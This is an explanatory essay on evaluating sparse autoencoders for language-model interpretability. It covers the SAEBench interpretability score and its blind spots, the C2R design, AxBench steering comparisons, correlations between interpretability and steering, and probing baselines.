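Several later studies use the version in SAEBench, which works as follows:

1. Karvonen and colleagues run the model on two million tokens, in passages of 128 tokens, and sample 1,000 features that are not dead (a dead feature never fires).
2. GPT-4o-mini labels each feature after reading its strongest passages and some others, drawn with a probability proportional to their activation.
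3. A judge reads the label and 14 unmarked passages in random order. Two are among the feature's strongest, two come from the weighted draw, and ten are random.
4. The judge lists the passages that should activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of the 14 it gets right, and the dictionary's score is the average over all 1,000 features.

A judge that always answers no would score 0.71, so the useful range of scores is 0.71 to 1. Strong firings are also overrepresented in the activating test passages. In the invented school-grades example, they are 11% of all firings but would make up about 63% of those passages.

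### What the average leaves out

Dead features don't count towards the average, and very rare ones can hardly be scored. A feature that fires on one token in a million should fire about twice in two million tokens, but the test needs four activating examples.

Suppose dictionary A has 10,000 working features with an average score of 0.85. Dictionary B also has 10,000 features, but 4,000 are dead and the rest average 0.90. B gets the better published score. But if 70% of A's working features and 80% of B's have accurate labels, A has 7,000 usable features and B has only 4,800.

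The average also gives every feature the same weight, however often it fires. Suppose 100 of a dictionary's 10,000 features each fire on 10% of tokens, score 0.72 and have no recognisable meaning. The other 9,900 each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.90. The published average would be 0.898, but the 100 unreadable features account for half of all firings, and an average weighted by firings would be 0.81. Someone who uses this SAE to read what the model is doing at a typical token will find it much less clear than they would expect from the published score.

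### Where the rankings disagree

SAEBench has seven other metrics. They include sparse probing, the RAVEL editing test and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the test that removes the features most tied to one class of text. The other four are:

- Loss recovered replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's ability to predict the next token survives.
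- The absorption metric measures how much of the signal for a word's first letter comes from features other than the main ones for that letter.
- The unlearning test forces features that fire on biology text to negative values. It measures how far the model's accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology while its accuracy on unrelated questions stays above 99%.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for example, every professor is male and every nurse is female. The researchers remove features related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at telling professions apart on a balanced set.

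The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (best accuracy − accuracy before)

If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, a classifier trained directly on professions is right 90% of the time, and removing the features raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 69%, the score is 0.3.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Among SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK recovered the most loss and Matryoshka came fifth when fewer than 100 features were active per token. But Matryoshka scored best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at common sparsity levels. The original ReLU design recovered the least loss, but with more than 200 active features it had the best sparse probing results when the probe could use only one feature. Rankings also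 depend on the model. Matryoshka's lead on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics poorly.

Larger dictionaries improve some metrics and worsen others. As the number of features grows from 4,000 to 65,000, the interpretability score and loss recovered generally rise for every design. Absorption gets worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR falls for most. Public SAEs with up to a million features show much the same pattern. Larger dictionaries therefore look better when judged by interpretability score, even though other studies found that they had lower sensitivity and Clarity.

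Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the eight metrics into one number. The metrics differ in scale and noise, and any set of weights would be arbitrary.

### The score in a paper about a new design

Papers that propose a new SAE design often report the interpretability score as one sign of success. The C2R method from Jin and colleagues is a good example. It adds a penalty to the training loss for each feature i and the feature j whose direction is most similar:

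ρ² × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (set to zero if negative), and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the feature's summed squared activations over a batch of tokens. Suppose a concept appears twice in the batch, at strengths 3 and 4. If one feature covers both appearances, its norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If two features cover one appearance each, their norms add up to 3 + 4 = 7. The penalty therefore pushes the SAE toward keeping the concept in one feature.

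Jin and colleagues trained C2R and three other designs five times each. One of the three, OrtSAE, penalises features with similar directions. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Design | Interpretability score | Absorption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.931 ± 0.010 | 0.191 ± 0.024 |
| Matryoshka | 0.931 ± 0.012 | 0.036 ± 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.930 ± 0.008 | 0.082 ± 0.020 |
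| C2R | 0.931 ± 0.005 | 0.066 ± 0.019 |

BatchTopK has about five times as much absorption as Matryoshka, but their interpretability scores are the same. The scores probably match because the test passages, like newly written text, seldom include the words that a feature has lost to other features.

The paper's abstract says that C2R enhances interpretability, but its main text says that the method does not significantly affect the interpretability score. The evidence for improvement comes from the absorption results and other measures of the dictionary's structure. The interpretability score mostly shows that the new penalty did no harm, which is a reasonable use of the score.

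In five further comparisons, with other models, layers or training text, C2R scored highest three times and Matryoshka and BatchTopK once each. In four of the five, the top design led by about 0.01 or less, which is similar to the variation between repeated runs of one design. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could have named any of the three designs as the most interpretable.

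Counting dead features would also change the comparison. About 4.6% of OrtSAE's features were dead, compared with less than 1% for the other designs. If each dead feature scored zero, OrtSAE's score would drop from 0.930 to about 0.887, while BatchTopK's would stay at 0.931. Zero may be too harsh, since a dead feature doesn't mislead anyone, but this choice affects OrtSAE's score far more than any difference between the designs in the table.

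### What choosing by score can reward

Jin and colleagues also tried C2R without the ρ² weight, so that the penalty applied whether or not two features had similar directions. This version had the highest interpretability score in the paper, 0.987, but was the worst at preserving the model's behaviour. Replacing the activations with its reconstruction changed the model's output about four times as much as using the standard version's reconstruction. Jin and colleagues rejected it for this reason, but anyone choosing by interpretability score alone would have picked it.

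They do not report what its features respond to, so we can't tell why it scored so well. One way to raise the average is to divide broad features into narrow ones. Suppose a dictionary has 100 features that each score 0.85. If 50 of them each split into ten single-word features that score 0.98, the dictionary has 550 features and its average rises to 0.97. The 50 unsplit features are no easier to understand, and the split ones may be less useful because a reader now needs ten features to follow one concept. Karvonen and colleagues think this kind of splitting explains why most designs get worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grow.

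Goodhart's law expresses the worry that a measure stops being informative once people optimise for it. There is limited evidence of this for SAE interpretability scores. The C2R experiment shows that a damaged SAE can still score highly, and the scaling results show that the score can improve while other properties get worse. Neither shows that researchers have adopted a bad design because of its score. Jin and colleagues chose their penalty strength by other criteria, and three of the four strengths they did not choose had higher interpretability scores. The score also often fails to distinguish between designs, which makes it hard to optimise by choosing among them.

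Reconstruction at a given sparsity has been a target for much longer. Karvonen and colleagues say that most work on improving SAEs has mainly measured this tradeoff, and their results show that gains on it don't reliably carry over to other tests. In principle, an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything with one active feature per token, by storing a list of every activation the model has produced. An interpretability score helps guard against this failure, but it would be a poor target on its own.

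### Steering and its baselines

A better test of progress is whether SAEs help with a task, compared with simpler ways of doing it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for making Gemma 2 models write about a given concept. They took the concepts from the labels of public SAE features, 500 for each of four combinations of model and layer. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how well it followed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

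steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A response entirely about bridges therefore scores zero if it is unrelated to the question.

Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than even difference-in-means, a simple method that steers with the average activation on text containing the concept minus the average on text without it. SAEs also did worse than this method on a second task, detecting whether a text contains the concept. That test included hard cases in which a related word appears in another sense.

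Competing methods such as difference-in-means had an advantage because they learned from 144 examples per concept, while the SAE had only a feature and its existing label. If the label is wrong, the SAE steers towards the wrong thing. For the feature that fires on "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt", difference-in-means would learn from new text about belts, while the SAE would have to steer towards belts using a feature for the idiom. *AxBench* therefore tests labels as well as dictionaries. This makes it a fair test for someone who wants to pick features by their labels, but it penalises the dictionary for labelling errors.

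### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared the two benchmarks directly. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, each with about 16,000 features. They gave each SAE an interpretability score from SAEBench and an average steering score from *AxBench* on 100 of its labelled features. They then measured whether the two scores ranked the SAEs in the same order, using Kendall's rank correlation:

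τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Across all 90 SAEs, the tie-corrected Kendall's τ between interpretability score and steering performance was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). If there were no ties, this would mean that the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

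Part of this link may come from the labels. The steering judge checks for the concept named in the label, so a bad label can lower both scores. Since both scores depend on the label, 0.30 is fairly low.

Most features steer the model badly, so Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis after selecting features with large effects. They amplified one feature at a time and recorded the change in the log probability of the model's most likely next token. For example, if amplifying a feature raises this probability from 50% to 90%, its logarithm changes by 0.59. They ranked features by the size of this change, tried groups from the ranking and, for each SAE, kept the group that steered best.

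Selection raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 on Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.14 to 0.29 on Gemma 2 9B. The paper reports an average advantage of 52.5% over selection by output score, but the averages in its table imply advantages of 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models. The highest of these scores, 0.40, is low on a scale that goes up to 2.

The table shows τ before and after selection.

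| SAEs compared | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| About 50 active features per token | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| About 820 active features per token | −0.05 | 0.01 |

After selection, the overall correlation is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.26). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness for steering diverge most among the features that matter most for control.

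That conclusion goes a little further than the data. The interpretability score is an average over 1,000 features of an SAE, while the steering score after selection comes from a small group of them. A dictionary could have a mediocre average and still contain a few clear features that steer well. Testing whether clear features steer worse would require comparing the two scores feature by feature. Keeping the best of several groups also adds some luck to the steering score, which would weaken any correlation. The result does support Wang and colleagues' advice not to choose an SAE for steering by its interpretability score.

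The first column also offers some support for the score, because the correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, which are closer to those people normally use. It was close to zero or negative in SAEs with more than 500 active features. Each sparsity row covers only 15 SAEs from three models, though, so these figures are uncertain.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut *AxBench*. When they used a supervised procedure to choose and label features, SAEs could come close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights. Poor selection and labelling therefore probably explain much of the earlier failure. Matching LoRA would still leave SAEs behind prompting on the original ranking, and using a supervised procedure gives up some of the appeal of SAEs, which need no labelled examples. The features they chose with only the interpretability-based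 parts of the procedure were "surprisingly causal of their identified labels", which is more encouraging for labels.

### Detecting a known concept

Two other results from 2025 concern classification, where the usual baseline is a linear probe trained on the model's activations. An SAE's features are computed from those activations, so they can't contain information the activations lack. But the features might make the relevant information easier to find, especially when training data are scarce or unreliable.

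In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs by training probes on their features under difficult conditions. These probes did not consistently beat the baselines. SAEs had at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations, detecting poor-quality datasets and training probes that read several tokens, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results on all three. The researchers do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe these findings as substantially more negative than their earlier ones. They also warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

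Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Such prompts are a demanding test of whether a classifier has learned the concept or just the wording of its examples. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team found needed little compute and were very effective. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research for the time being. The decision carried some weight because members of the team had developed gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

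These studies weaken the broad assumption that a dictionary full of readable features must be useful, though they did not test whether features with higher interpretability scores make better classifiers. They also make some earlier SAE successes less convincing. If a simple baseline does a task as well as an SAE, the SAE's success is weak evidence that it found something special.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

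Defenders of SAEs can reply that these tasks favour the baselines because the researcher already knows the target. A researcher with a set of harmful prompts can train a probe to detect others like them, but can't train one for a property nobody has thought of. An SAE offers thousands of labelled features to browse, one of which may represent a property the researcher had not considered. Wang and colleagues similarly expect feature descriptions to stay valuable for filtering data and creating targeted training data, though they did not test this.

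The evidence so far is mixed. Two of the tasks Kantamneni and colleagues tried, finding spurious correlations and spotting poor datasets, are close to exploration, and simple methods matched SAEs on both. In 2026, Ma and colleagues found that candidate "reasoning features" mostly tracked the style and wording of reasoning text, so browsing can also produce false leads. Jørgensen and Hansen's result, however, suggests that careful labelling can lead people to features that behave as labelled, although their benchmark begins with a known concept.

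A fairer test of exploration would plant an unexpected property in a model or dataset and give one group of researchers an SAE and another group simpler tools, such as text search or clustering. It would measure how often each group finds the property and how many false leads it follows. Accurate labels would matter more here than in probing, because people would use them to decide where to look. The dictionary would also need to contain a feature for the planted property, which an average interpretability score does not measure, since a dictionary with ten perfectly labelled features would score 1.0 and still miss almost everything in the model.
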